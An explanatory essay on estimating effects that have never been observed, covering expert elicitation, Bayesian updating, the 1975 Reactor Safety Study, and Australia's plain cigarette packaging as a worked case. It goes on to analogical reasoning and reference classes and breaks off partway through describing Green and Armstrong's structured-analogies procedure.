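# Estimating effects without precedent: analogy, expert elicitation and Bayesian encoding

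## What it means to estimate an effect that has never been observed

Governments and companies often have to make decisions that depend on an effect nobody has yet seen, such as what a law will do in the first country to pass it or how many people a new kind of accident would kill. Australia faced such a question before it became the first country to require plain cigarette packaging. Past results can't answer these questions directly, so decision-makers ask experts for judgements, preferably numerical ones. Expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining these judgements, usually as probabilities or ranges, and Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine them with existing or later data. *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future* (Bolger and Wright, 2016) lists earthquakes, volcanoes, climate change and threats to the food supply among the subjects on which analysts have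 used elicitation.

### Effect, direction and size

*Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, a paper on the statistics of public health, defines an effect as the numerical contrast between an outcome under one action and the same outcome under another, in the same person or population. The other action is the baseline, and the word "effect" has no meaning without it. For example, smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking, but can prevent it compared with smoking two packs.

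For a new law, the usual baseline is what would have happened without it, which may differ from what happened the year before. Suppose a city has 500 road injuries a year, lowers its speed limit, and counts 400 injuries the following year. Injuries fell by 100, but if safer cars would have reduced them to 450 anyway, the speed limit prevented 50.

Nobody can observe both sides of this comparison. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and usually credit it to Donald Rubin's work in 1974 and to Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. A textbook section on the *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of a patient, Joyce, who would live four more years with the standard treatment but only one with a new kind of surgery. If she gets the standard treatment, her doctors see that she lives four years but never learn that she would have lived one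 after surgery. Before she is treated, they can see neither outcome, and anyone estimating the effect of an untried law is in the same position.

Such a person may want to know the direction of the effect (whether the law raises or lowers injuries), its size, or how sure anyone can be of either. An expert may be much surer of the direction than the size, or the reverse. For example, an expert may be almost certain that a tax will reduce drinking but have little idea whether the reduction will be 1% or 15%. Another may be confident that a change in the school timetable will move test scores by less than one point but be unable to say in which direction.

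The size of an effect also depends on how it is measured. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, a treatment has an effect if the outcomes with and without it differ, and the size of that effect can be the difference between the outcomes or, for positive quantities, their ratio. The choice matters when someone uses a result from one place to predict the effect in another. If a law cuts smoking from 20% of adults to 18%, the rate falls by two percentage points, or one tenth. In a country where 10% of adults smoke, the same difference would leave 8% smoking and the same ratio would leave 9%, and the original result is not enough to tell which to expect.

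### How much is missing

Even when an effect has no historical data, there are usually data on something related. Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement*, say that experts are suited to estimating quantities that cannot be measured in practice but are related to quantities that can. They place these problems between two extremes. The speed of light in a vacuum does not need an expert panel because physicists have already measured it satisfactorily, and a panel could not help with the existence of God because there are no experts on it in the relevant sense. Toxicity in humans falls between these extremes, since toxicologists do not test it directly but have results for other species. So does the spread of a toxic plume 50 km from its source, which engineers cannot measure in practice, although they can measure the spread at 1 km.

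The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), an ancestor of today's nuclear risk assessments, used a great deal of related data to estimate the risks of accidents at commercial nuclear plants in the United States. No such plant had yet had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity, so the risks "had to be estimated, rather than measured". Norman Rasmussen, the engineering professor who directed the study, and his team had failure data for pumps, pipes and valves, weather data from reactor sites, census counts of nearby residents, and descriptions of evacuations in non-nuclear emergencies. They also had the normal rates of cancer and thyroid illness as a baseline.

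Even the absence of accidents gave some information about their probability. Reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting their fuel. If the chance of a melt were one in 100 per reactor per year, a record that clean would occur only about 13% of the time, so it is evidence against a rate that high. But it barely helps distinguish one in 1,000 from one in 20,000, because a clean record is likely at both rates (82% and 99%).

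Nobody has data on the effect of a new law, but there may be data on a related law elsewhere, on one step in the causal chain (such as whether drivers slow down when the sign changes), or only on the baseline. Even plentiful data require judgement, since someone has to decide whether the past is still a guide. Bolger and Wright think that forecasters can do without expert judgement of uncertainty only over short horizons, with good records and a stable environment, and that these conditions rarely hold in practice.

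### Three sources an expert can draw on

An expert with no direct data can start from analogues, which are past cases with known outcomes that resemble the unprecedented one. Rasmussen's team, for example, modelled evacuation from a reactor accident on other kinds of evacuation. But people may flee radiation differently than they flee a flood, and the analogue contains no information about that difference.

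An expert can also start from the causal mechanism, breaking the effect into steps, estimating each and combining the estimates. Rasmussen's team used fault trees, diagrams that trace the failure of a whole system back to failures of its parts, to calculate the probability of a breakdown nobody had seen from records on the parts. The result is only as reliable as the list of steps and the assumptions that link them. If two cooling pumps each fail one time in 100, and fail independently, both are down one time in 10,000. If they also share a power supply that fails one time in 1,000, both are down about eleven times in 10,000, so an analyst who overlooked the shared supply would underestimate the risk by a factor of about eleven.

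Using general base rates requires the least knowledge of the case. The expert starts with the usual size of effects of this broad kind in a set of past cases, called a reference class. If most traffic measures have changed injuries by less than 10%, a prediction of a 40% fall needs a strong argument. But a base rate leaves out whatever is special about the new measure, and that may be the reason for trying it.

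### Ranges, calibration and revision by data

Goossens and Cooke argue that a best estimate is not enough for a decision, because it doesn't show how far away the true value may be. Experts therefore give ranges with probabilities. Suppose a road-safety expert estimates that a new speed limit will prevent 60 injuries a year, with a 90% range of 20 to 120. This usually means she sees a 5% chance that it will prevent fewer than 20, which includes the chance that it increases injuries, and a 5% chance that it will prevent more than 120.

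Calibration is the match between the probabilities an expert states and how often she turns out to be right. If she gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities, about 18 should contain the true value. If only 13 do, her ranges are too narrow and she is overconfident. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, reports that in some studies perhaps as few as 65% of people's 95% ranges contained the truth. He cautions that this may have causes other than overconfidence. Researchers may pick questions with surprising answers, which would make even sensible ranges miss, and people asked for a 95% range may simply give one that they think is "very likely" to be right. An expert can also be well calibrated without knowing much, by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

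A prior distribution states what someone believes about a quantity before seeing data on it. In a simplified version with only two possibilities, the expert gives a 60% probability that the speed limit reduces injuries and 40% that it does nothing. The city then tries the limit in one district, and injuries there fall. She judges that a fall like this would occur in 80% of trials if the limit works and in 30%, by chance, if it does nothing. Among 100 cities in this position, the limit would work in 60, and 48 of those would see a fall. It would do nothing in the other 40, and 12 of those would see a fall. The limit works in 48 of the 60 cities with a fall, so her probability should rise from 60% to 80%, and this revised belief is called the posterior. The same rule, Bayes's theorem, also turns a prior distribution over many possible effect sizes into a posterior distribution.

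In the Los Alamos paper *Common Problems in the Elicitation and Analysis of Expert Opinion*, the first problem Meyer lists is that experts are not naturally Bayesian and fail to revise their beliefs as new information comes in. That is a reason to use a formula to revise them. But for an effect without precedent, there may be no data to revise them with, and until there are, the prior distribution is the estimate.

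### Where formal elicitation came from

*Formal Expert Judgement* (Simola, Mengolini and Bolado-Lavin, 2005) traces the formal use of expert opinion to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked almost exclusively for the US Air Force in the 1950s. In a 1951 RAND study, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. One expert answered 167, and another gave a figure more than twice as high (heise online, *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*). *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the study's method, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires and receive feedback on the group's opinions in between.

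Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that in most cases Delphi answers converged from round to round. Answers can converge and still be wrong, however, and Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique published by RAND itself, judged the technique unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Goossens and Cooke point out that early Delphi panels also gave single numbers with no indication of uncertainty, an omission that matters for decisions. Simola and colleagues thought in 2005 that use of Delphi had fallen dramatically, but according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026) it is now standard in high-stakes fields, although a three-round study typically takes three to four months.

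Frank Ramsey in 1926, Bruno de Finetti in 1937 and Leonard Savage in 1954 developed theories that treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, which an observer can infer from that person's choices. Someone who is indifferent between winning £10 if the speed limit works and winning £10 for drawing a red ball from an urn with 70 red balls in 100 gives the speed limit a 70% probability of working. A probability defined this way can apply to an event that has never happened and may happen only once. O'Hagan notes that decision-makers began to take the idea seriously in the 1960s and 1970s, just as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman were documenting systematic errors in how people judge probabilities.

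Both developments were recent when Rasmussen's team published its results in 1975, after three years' work costing about four million dollars. Goossens and Cooke consider the study the first to use expert judgement extensively. The team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and the uncertainty on its accident probabilities at about a factor of five either way. Critics attacked the calculations, and the commission set up an outside review. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound but could not say whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. It could be too low because the team had handled failures with a common cause badly, or too high because the team had given no credit for operators' ability to improvise. The reviewers were certain only that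 the margins of error were too narrow. One of them, von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with much confidence that the risk lay well below the limit set by the accident-free record.

The commission's historian, Thomas Wellock, describes what happened next in a web history also titled *The Reactor Safety Study*. The commission accepted the criticism and told its staff to use such methods with caution. Two months later, in 1979, an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania destroyed a reactor. The accident involved a small loss of coolant and operator error. Rasmussen's team had named both as significant contributors to the risk, and the method came back into favour.

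The reviewers had also complained that nobody could follow a calculation all the way through the 1975 report. Later researchers on elicitation have largely tried to make judgements open to inspection. Goossens and Cooke credit another American reactor study, NUREG-1150 of 1990, with the first structured procedure for the whole elicitation process. Their own group in Delft added tests of the experts.

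### Why accuracy is hard to check

Three Mile Island shows how little a single event can settle. If the chance of a core melt was one in 20,000 per reactor per year, the fifty or so American plants running in 1975 had roughly a one in 100 chance of a core melt among them by early 1979. At one in 2,000, that chance was roughly one in ten. If Three Mile Island counts as a core melt, it was about ten times as probable under the higher rate. Someone who began 95% sure of the lower rate, and saw the higher one as the only alternative, should still have been about two-thirds sure of the lower rate after the accident.

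Many estimates are even harder to check because other causes also affect the outcome. Rasmussen's team calculated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would cause 170 extra cancers a year in an exposed population that would have 17,000 a year anyway, and expected that nobody could detect the increase. Acting on an estimate can also make it impossible to test. If parliament drops a proposed law because experts predict it will do harm, no one finds out whether the experts were right.

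As a result, few experts have a track record on this kind of question. Bolger and Wright say there is usually little or no objective data on experts' performance, except in short-term work such as weather forecasting, where the outcome is known the next day. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander observe that using experts, consulting several of them and following a formal technique each raise confidence in a safety analysis. They ask whether that confidence is justified.

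The evidence on this is indirect. In laboratory experiments on judgement, psychologists know the right answer and can vary one thing at a time, but they often use students as subjects and ask questions remote from anyone's profession. Analysts also ask experts seed questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers the analysts know or will soon learn. This measures calibration directly, but an expert who estimates a plume well at 1 km may still be wrong about it at 50 km. Researchers have also asked people to forecast the results of trials before anyone has seen them. These forecasts concern effects in the strict sense, since a control group supplies the baseline, but they cover only effects that someone was able to test in a trial. Elicitations made for real decisions come closest to the case of interest, and some are now old enough to compare with events. They are few,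 however, and scoring one requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

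## A case with a known sequel: plain cigarette packaging in Australia

Since December 2012, Australian shops have had to sell cigarettes in drab brown packs with larger health warnings and the brand name in a standard font. As the policy was coming in, Pechey, Spiegelhalter and Marteau asked experts to estimate its effect on smoking (*Impact of plain packaging of tobacco products on smoking*, 2013). Other researchers have since tried to measure the effect.

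### The question and the answers

Pechey and colleagues invited 45 tobacco-control experts, 15 each from the UK, Australasia and North America. Thirty-three agreed to take part, but only seven were from North America. All 33 were given the same review of studies on how people respond to plain packs beforehand. The review included no figures for the likely effect on smoking rates.

In a telephone interview, the interviewer told each expert the current smoking rate for a country in their region and asked them to estimate the rate two years after plain packaging began, assuming that everything else, including prices and other tobacco laws, stayed the same. The current rate was therefore the baseline. Each expert gave most likely, lowest and highest values, and the interviewer checked that they would be "extremely surprised", meaning a 1% chance, if the true rate fell outside this range. The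 experts then did the same for the percentage of children trying smoking, and explained their reasoning.

The table gives the answers as changes in percentage points.

| | Adults who smoke | Children trying smoking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely change, median expert | −1 | −3 |
| Most likely change, all experts | −3 to 0 | −7.1 to −0.4 |
| Largest plausible fall, median expert | −2.25 | −6.1 |
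| Other end of the range, median expert | 0 | 0 |
| Other end of the range, all experts | −1 to +1 | −5.1 to +3.9 |

The experts largely agreed on direction. None thought a rise was the most likely outcome, although a few gave ranges that included one. They disagreed much more about size, with best estimates for adults running from no effect to a fall of three points. The three regions did not differ noticeably, but within each region the experts' stated uncertainty left about 90% of the variation between them unexplained. With disagreement that large, some of the ranges must have been too narrow, whatever the true effect was. The headline range of 0 to 2.25 points describes a typical expert's uncertainty and leaves out most of this disagreement. Pooling all the experts' distributions could include it.

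### How the experts reasoned

Many experts started from analogues such as bans on smoking in public places, advertising bans, price rises and education campaigns, which they recalled had tended to cut adult smoking by half a percentage point to one percentage point a year. But smoking was already declining in Australia, and if the falls they recalled included some of that decline, the figures overstate the policies' effects.

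Others reasoned from how plain packaging might reduce smoking. One British expert pointed out that only about 3% of smokers who try to quit succeed. If 21% of adults smoke and every smoker tried to quit, the smoking rate would fall by about 0.6 percentage points. Twenty experts expected a larger effect on children, who are not yet addicted and may care more about how a pack looks. But when fewer children start smoking, the adult rate takes years to reflect it, and 14 experts said two years was too short to see the full effect.

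Many of the experts were uncomfortable giving precise figures without direct evidence, and a few refused to give any. Twelve also objected that it was unrealistic to ask about one policy with all else held constant, because tobacco policies are never introduced alone.

### The opposite prediction

Two reports had argued that plain packaging could increase smoking, because without branding to tell products apart, smokers would switch to cheaper cigarettes, and smuggled and counterfeit ones would become more available. One was written for Philip Morris International. The other came from the Adam Smith Institute, a London think tank, and according to Pechey and colleagues, its funder received some money from the tobacco industry. Action on Smoking and Health, a campaigning charity that the UK Department of Health partly funded, paid for a critique of the Philip Morris report.

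The same department funded the research unit that ran the elicitation, while the government was consulting on whether to adopt the policy. Pechey and colleagues say the department had no role in the study, and they declare no interests of their own. But one of their experts was advising the Australian government on the design of the policy, another was that government's expert witness in litigation over it, and several had links to anti-smoking groups. A standard list of criteria for choosing experts includes impartiality and having no stake in the findings. Pechey and colleagues dealt with these two criteria by publishing the experts' interests, and they acknowledge that some of the panel may not have known the economic arguments against the policy well.

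The two sides were also predicting slightly different things. The opponents expected smoking to rise because cigarettes would become cheaper, but the experts had been told to assume stable prices. Several experts raised the problem anyway and said governments should raise taxes to stop plain packaging from driving prices down.

Tobacco companies argued that there was no evidence plain packaging would work. They wanted the evidence to include "real-world" results before the policy came in, according to *Countering Industry Arguments Against Plain Packaging*, a page from Tobacco Tactics, a University of Bath project that monitors the industry. The first country to adopt a policy cannot have such results beforehand.

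### What happened to smoking in Australia

In its official review of the policy, the Australian government used *Study of the Impact of the Tobacco Plain Packaging Measure*, an analysis by the economist Chipty (2016). The Department of Health had retained her, and she had already testified for Australia in trade disputes over the law. She used a monthly survey of about 4,500 people aged 14 and over, running from 2001 to September 2015. On average, 19.4% of respondents smoked in the 34 months before the packaging change and 17.2% in the 34 months after it, a fall of 2.2 percentage points.

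To estimate how much of this fall the new packs caused, Chipty fitted a statistical model to the whole period. It allowed for a long-term trend, tax rises, the picture warnings introduced in 2006, and characteristics such as age, income and education. By this model, 17.77% of people would have smoked without the new packs, so the packs lowered smoking by 0.55 percentage points (95% interval 0.095 to 1.01), about a quarter of the total fall.

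This figure includes the effect of larger health warnings, which Australia introduced at the same time and which Chipty could not separate from the effect of the plain design. It also depends heavily on the trend. If the packs made smoking decline faster year by year, some of their effect would appear in the trend instead of the estimate, and Chipty thinks her estimate is too low for this reason. But if something else made smoking fall faster after December 2012, the estimate would wrongly include that extra decline.

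*Assessing the Sales Impact of Plain Packaging Regulation for Cigarettes* (Bonfrer, Chintagunta and colleagues, 2020) describes how other researchers reached different conclusions from the same survey. Kaul and Wolf, working under contract for Philip Morris, found no evidence that the packs reduced smoking. Diethelm and Farley changed some of Kaul and Wolf's assumptions, including how to treat the trend, and found that smoking fell by 3.7% of its previous level (Chipty's estimate of half a percentage point is about 3.1% on the same basis). Davidson and Silva later looked for a break in the series in December 2012 and found none.

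Chipty's estimate is about half the experts' median of one percentage point, although the two are not strictly comparable. Hers is an average over almost three years for people aged 14 and over, and it includes the effect of the larger health warnings. The experts estimated the effect of plain packaging on adults after two years.

### New Zealand as the baseline

Another way to estimate what would have happened without the policy is to look at a similar country that did not adopt it. If smoking falls by three points in Australia and two in New Zealand, the estimated effect of the policy is a one-point reduction. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that smoking would have fallen equally in both countries without the policy.

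New Zealand did not introduce plain packs until 2018. Underwood, Sun and Welters (2020), in *The effectiveness of plain packaging in discouraging tobacco consumption in Australia*, made this comparison using data up to five years after the change. They found no significant effect on the share of people who smoked, but they found that smokers switched to cheaper cigarettes, spent less and smoked more, which is close to what the policy's opponents had predicted. The study had no specific funding, and its authors declared no conflict of interest.

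Several tobacco-control researchers attacked the study in comments collected in the Science Media Centre's *Australia's plain tobacco packaging didn't reduce number of smokers*. Simon Chapman, who had co-written a 2008 paper making the case for plain packaging, pointed out that New Zealand raised tobacco tax by 10% each January from 2011 to 2013. Australia had no real increase between April 2010 and December 2013. If the taxes reduced smoking in New Zealand, they would hide a benefit of plain packs in Australia. Underwood and colleagues left price and tax out of their model because these were too closely correlated with the time trend. The size of the resulting bias is unclear because Australia's own series of 12.5% tax rises, which began in December 2013, fell within the period studied.

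Ron Borland, who had advised the Australian government on introducing the policy, objected that the data were too weak and that some earlier studies had more statistical power. A study with too little power to reliably detect a fall of half a point may find "no significant effect" even if Chipty is right.

Bonfrer and colleagues also used New Zealand as the control, but they studied shop sales from 2011 to 2013 and adjusted for price. Without control variables, they found a small fall in Australian sales that could have been due to chance. Adding price made the fall larger and statistically significant, and their main estimate is a 7.5% fall in monthly sales. One of the four researchers had advised the Australian government on the policy's likely effectiveness. Their result supports Chapman's point that price matters, but it also shows how much the estimate depends on the model. Holding price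 constant removes any effect the packs had by making cigarettes cheaper, which brings the estimate closer to the question the experts answered. Underwood and colleagues left price out, which keeps that effect but lets New Zealand's taxes distort the comparison.

Wayne Hall, an emeritus professor at the University of Queensland, observed that earlier evaluators were either advocates of the policy or researchers with tobacco funding, and that their findings matched their commitments. The Adam Smith Institute wrote in *The plain truth on plain packaging* that the 2020 result "should come as no surprise".

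The evidence for the mechanism opponents proposed is also mixed. Greenhalgh and Scollo (2019), in *Real-world research on the effects of plain packaging*, a review published by Cancer Council Victoria, report that more smokers moved to cheap brands, but the prices they paid rose and the amount they said they smoked did not change significantly. There was also little sign of a large rise in smuggling. In a national survey, the share of smokers who said they used unbranded loose tobacco fell from 4.9% in 2010 to 3.8% in 2016. Industry-commissioned reports gave much higher figures for illicit tobacco, but critics dispute their methods. Cancer Council Australia, for its part, had campaigned for the policy.

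### Children

The experts expected the largest effect among children, but it is harder to find an estimate to compare with their three points. The essay *The slow burn devastating impact of tobacco plain packaging*, by a supporter of the policy, cites a survey of more than 23,000 Australian high-school pupils that found the lowest smoking rates since the series began in 1984. This alone is weak evidence that plain packaging had an effect, because each new survey finds a record low when smoking is steadily declining.

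Greenhalgh and Scollo describe more specific evidence from school surveys in two large states. Among pupils who had recently seen cigarette packs, the share who had never smoked and were certain they would not smoke in the next year rose significantly between 2011 and 2013, while the shares who were experimenting or smoking regularly fell. Greenhalgh and Scollo think the packs contributed, since there were no real price increases or other major policy changes in those years. But the surveys had no comparison group, so they cannot show how much of the fall would have happened anyway. As with adults, an industry-funded analysis found no effect on minors, and a reanalysis of the same data by the policy's supporters found a decline.

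### The estimates in use in Britain

Britain allows a second comparison, since 14 of the 33 experts made their estimates for the UK. Manufacturers there had to switch to plain packs in May 2016, and shops could sell their old stock for another year. Opazo Breton, Britton and colleagues (2021), in *Was the implementation of standardised tobacco packaging legislation in England*, analysed a survey of 278,219 people between 2006 and 2019 and found that the odds of being a smoker dropped by 7% after May 2017 (95% interval 1% to 13%). With about 18% of people smoking, that is a fall of roughly one percentage point, close to the experts' median. But minimum pack sizes and larger warnings came in with the plain packs, and there was no control country. In one version of the model, the odds of smoking rose by 29% among people aged 16 to 25, the opposite of what the experts' reasoning about young people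 would suggest.

The British government had relied on the elicitation when it decided to adopt the policy. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Post-Implementation Review of Tobacco Legislation* (2022) explains that officials reduced the experts' figures to allow for other new tobacco rules and assumed that plain packs would cut the number of adult smokers by about 3.75%. They expected roughly 200,000 people to quit in each of two years, with health benefits worth £26 billion. The experts' figures for children added another £2.8 billion. The total expected benefits were £30 billion, against costs of £5 billion, and almost all of those benefits were estimated from these telephone interviews.

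The department reviewed the estimate in 2022. It reduced the estimated benefits because fewer people were smoking by 2016 than it had forecast, but kept the experts' percentages. It judged them reasonable partly because smoking had fallen by 2.1 points between 2015 and 2017, of which the packs were supposed to account for only 0.6. This is a weak test, because an estimate of 0.1 or 2 points would also have passed.

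### What a single case can show

The 2.2-point fall in smoking in Australia can be observed directly, but the experts' figures for the effect of the packs, with all else constant, can only be compared with other estimates. For adults, these estimates moderately support the direction the experts predicted. Several analyses found a fall, and others found no effect distinguishable from zero. The main exception is an analysis by British tobacco manufacturers suggesting that smoking rose, which Opazo Breton and colleagues criticise for ignoring other influences on smoking.

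The evidence on the size of the effect is weaker. The experts' median of one point may be about right or twice the true effect, and it was too high by a larger factor if the effect was close to zero. Their typical range of 0 to 2.25 points fits nearly all the later estimates, but it was so wide that in Australia it could have missed only if the packs had increased smoking or had reduced it by more than the entire fall. Even a clear success would be little evidence that the experts were well calibrated.

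This case also cannot show that the experts added anything to the analogues they started from. Earlier policies had seemed to cut smoking by at least half a percentage point a year. Someone who knew only that figure and doubled it to cover two years would also have predicted a fall of one percentage point.

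## Reasoning from similar cases: the logic and the experiments

Someone who predicts the effect of plain packaging from the effects of earlier tobacco laws is arguing by analogy. Paul Bartha describes the general form of such arguments in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013): two cases are alike in certain known ways, one has a further feature, and so the other may have it too. In this example, the earlier laws are the analogue, plain packaging is the target case, and the further feature is the effect.

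### Which similarities matter

Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy, because some similarities are irrelevant and only knowledge of the subject shows which. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid pointed out that other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on their axes and sometimes have moons, and concluded that they might well support life. He had found a fair number of similarities, but nobody knew whether any of them had much to do with life. According to Bartha, no one has found an acceptable rule for converting numbers of similarities and differences into a degree of support.

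Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed a stricter test in 1966. She listed the features of the two cases in adjacent columns, with similar features side by side and causal relations running down each column. In her view, a good analogy needs observable similarities between the cases, a causal relation in the known case between the shared features and the one being predicted, and no known difference in anything essential to that relation. Suppose a town lowered its speed limit and injuries fell because drivers slowed down and could stop in time for pedestrians. A second town is a good match if it also has many pedestrians and its drivers obey signs. Its population and climate matter only if they affect whether drivers slow down or can stop in time.

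Bartha thinks Hesse's conditions are on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the electricity in his laboratory, such as its colour and crooked path, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to the thirteenth, yet the analogy was good. When the predicted feature is the effect of a law, the analogue always contains a causal relation, because the law changed something there. But an expert may not know which local conditions the effect depended on.

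In the 1980s, the psychologist Dedre Gentner developed structure mapping, a theory of analogy based on relations rather than appearances. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding among different things, whether or not the things are alike. For example, people often reason about electric current by comparing it with flowing water. The two look nothing alike, but voltage drives current through a wire much as pressure drives water through a pipe. In the original theory, an analogy is better the more it matches whole systems of connected relations, such as chains of causes, instead of isolated facts.

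Bartha objects that a closer match in structure can make a conclusion less plausible. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is cold now, so it resembles Antarctica more than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. The theory therefore implies that the analogy supports life on Mars now more than life on Mars then. But cold makes life harder, so early Mars was probably the better place for it. In the same way, if the second town has more speed cameras than the first, the two are less alike, but a fall in injuries is more likely.

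Bartha's own account has two conditions. In the analogue, the shared features must be clearly connected to the further feature being inferred, and no critical difference may stop the same connection from holding in the target case. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* contains the objection that the account depends on undefined words such as "essential", "relevant" and "critical". The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general test can work, because each analogy depends on particular facts about its subject. Bartha replies that Norton's view would leave most analogies with no useful standard. The disagreement makes little practical difference to someone estimating an effect, because on either view she has to find out how the analogue worked.

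### Why the direction may carry over and the size may not

In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound might share morphine's narcotic effects, and later tests showed it was an effective painkiller. The curled tails suggested what kind of effect to expect, but not how much pain a given dose would relieve.

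Some analogies do support numerical estimates. Galileo saw points of light on the moon just beyond the edge of the sunlit part, as happens when the rising sun strikes mountains on Earth. He concluded that the moon has mountains, and he could estimate their height reasonably well because light and shadow follow the same geometry in both places. Engineers can likewise predict stresses in a planned structure from measurements of water in a system of pipes, because equations of the same form govern both, but such equations rarely exist for laws and social programmes.

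Suppose a lower speed limit cut average speeds in one town by 4 mph, and each 1 mph reduction prevented about 3% of injuries, so injuries fell by about 12%. The same causes operate in a second town, but enforcement is weak and drivers slow down by only 1 mph, so injuries fall by about 3%. The first town's result correctly predicts the direction of the effect in the second town but overstates its size by a factor of four. An expert can predict the direction knowing only that each causal step works in the same direction in both towns, but to predict the size she also needs to know how strong each step is.

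When a law has two opposing effects, even the direction of its net effect can depend on their sizes. If the new limit also pushes traffic into side streets where children play, total injuries could rise or fall depending on which effect is larger. Similarly, people disputed whether cheaper cigarettes would cancel the benefit of plain packs.

### Averaging several analogues

With several analogues, an expert can average their effects and give the most similar ones the most weight. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2006), in *Empirical Similarity*, study this rule as a model of how people reason and as a statistical method. If *e* is the effect in each analogue and *s* is that analogue's similarity to the target case, then

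estimate = (*s*₁*e*₁ + *s*₂*e*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*e*ₙ) ÷ (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ)

Suppose three earlier laws changed the share of drivers who speed by −0.5, −1.0 and −0.2 percentage points, and an expert gives them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Because the weights add up to 1, the estimate is the sum of the weighted effects, −0.30, −0.30 and −0.02, which is −0.62 percentage points. If a colleague thinks the second law is the closest match and swaps the first two weights, the estimate becomes −0.77. The two estimates differ by about a quarter, even though the experts agree on every fact about the three laws.

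Gilboa and colleagues suggest finding the weights from data. In their method, two cases are less similar the more they differ in characteristics such as size or age, and some characteristics can count more than others. The analyst sets how much each characteristic counts by finding the values that would have best predicted each past case from the ones before it. This could work for someone pricing a house from hundreds of earlier sales. An expert with three analogues that differ in a dozen ways has far too little data for this and must judge the weights herself.

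At one extreme, every case gets the same weight and the estimate is a simple average, −0.57 in the example. At the other extreme, only identical cases count, so a law without precedent has no cases to base an estimate on.

The rule also never gives an estimate outside the range of its analogues. If the new law is much stricter than all three earlier ones, its effect may well be larger in magnitude than −1.0, but no positive weights will produce that estimate. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness with trends. If a quantity has risen by one unit every year, a weighted average of past values will keep predicting a figure below the latest one. They present the rule as describing how someone combines data without forming a theory, and think it makes most sense when past cases arose in similar circumstances.

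### Choosing the cases

To average past cases, a forecaster must first choose which ones to include, and different choices can give very different answers. This is the reference class problem. The book chapter *The Outside View* illustrates it with Big Brown, a racehorse that was in a position to win the American Triple Crown, a series of three races. Before 1950 nearly 90% of horses in that position had succeeded, but since then only three out of twenty had. The chapter suggests that better breeding and larger fields made winning harder, which is a reason to use the later figure. Narrowing the class further to horses as fast as Big Brown would leave fewer than twenty cases.

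A reference class can also be too broad to be informative. The online essay *The Outside View's Domain* illustrates this with a mock dialogue in which Plato argues that life must come from death because waking comes from sleep. When his companion objects that these are different things, Plato accuses him of ignoring research on the value of comparing similar cases.

According to *Bias Busters*, a management article in McKinsey Quarterly, using the "correct" reference class can reduce estimation errors by 70%. But a forecaster doesn't know in advance which class is correct. The article also argues that the music company EMI, which entered the medical scanner market in the 1970s and lost it to competitors, could have foreseen its difficulties by studying similar ventures. The right ventures to study are much easier to pick once the outcome is known.

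In practice, people often use the first case that comes to mind instead of assembling a class. Gentner describes an experiment in which psychologists asked people to write a persuasive analogy for a situation that shared its underlying structure with a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when it did not. The problem may be smaller than these figures suggest, because things that look alike often work alike, and experts are better than novices at recalling cases with the same structure. But *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) points out that people may also stop at the first satisfactory analogy without checking others. The head of a major film studio told McKinsey's interviewers that he typically used one earlier film to forecast a new film's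 revenue, and had never used more than two.

A single remembered case can mislead because people tend to remember dramatic outcomes. In the example with three laws, an expert who recalls only the one with the largest effect will estimate −1.0 instead of −0.62. An uneventful case can mislead too. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport in Maine, its officials relied only on the port of Milford Haven in Wales, which they considered the most comparable site. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near there and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil.

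Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, argue that people are too optimistic because they treat each problem as unique and forecast from their own plans. They call this the inside view and contrast it with the outside view, which starts from the record of similar cases. In their best-known example, a team that included Kahneman was writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members expected to need 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, who had long experience of such projects, how similar teams had fared. This expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. He had known this when he made his own forecast but hadn't used it until Kahneman asked. The team took eight years. A single case can't show how often asking this question helps, but researchers have tried to test that.

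### Structured analogies and eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, designed a procedure to make experts look beyond the first analogy that supports their opinion. It has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the target case, if possible with a list of outcomes it might have.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar cases, preferably at least five.
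3. Each expert describes as many analogues as she can, without considering yet how similar they are.
4. She lists the similarities and differences, rates each analogue's similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one on the list.
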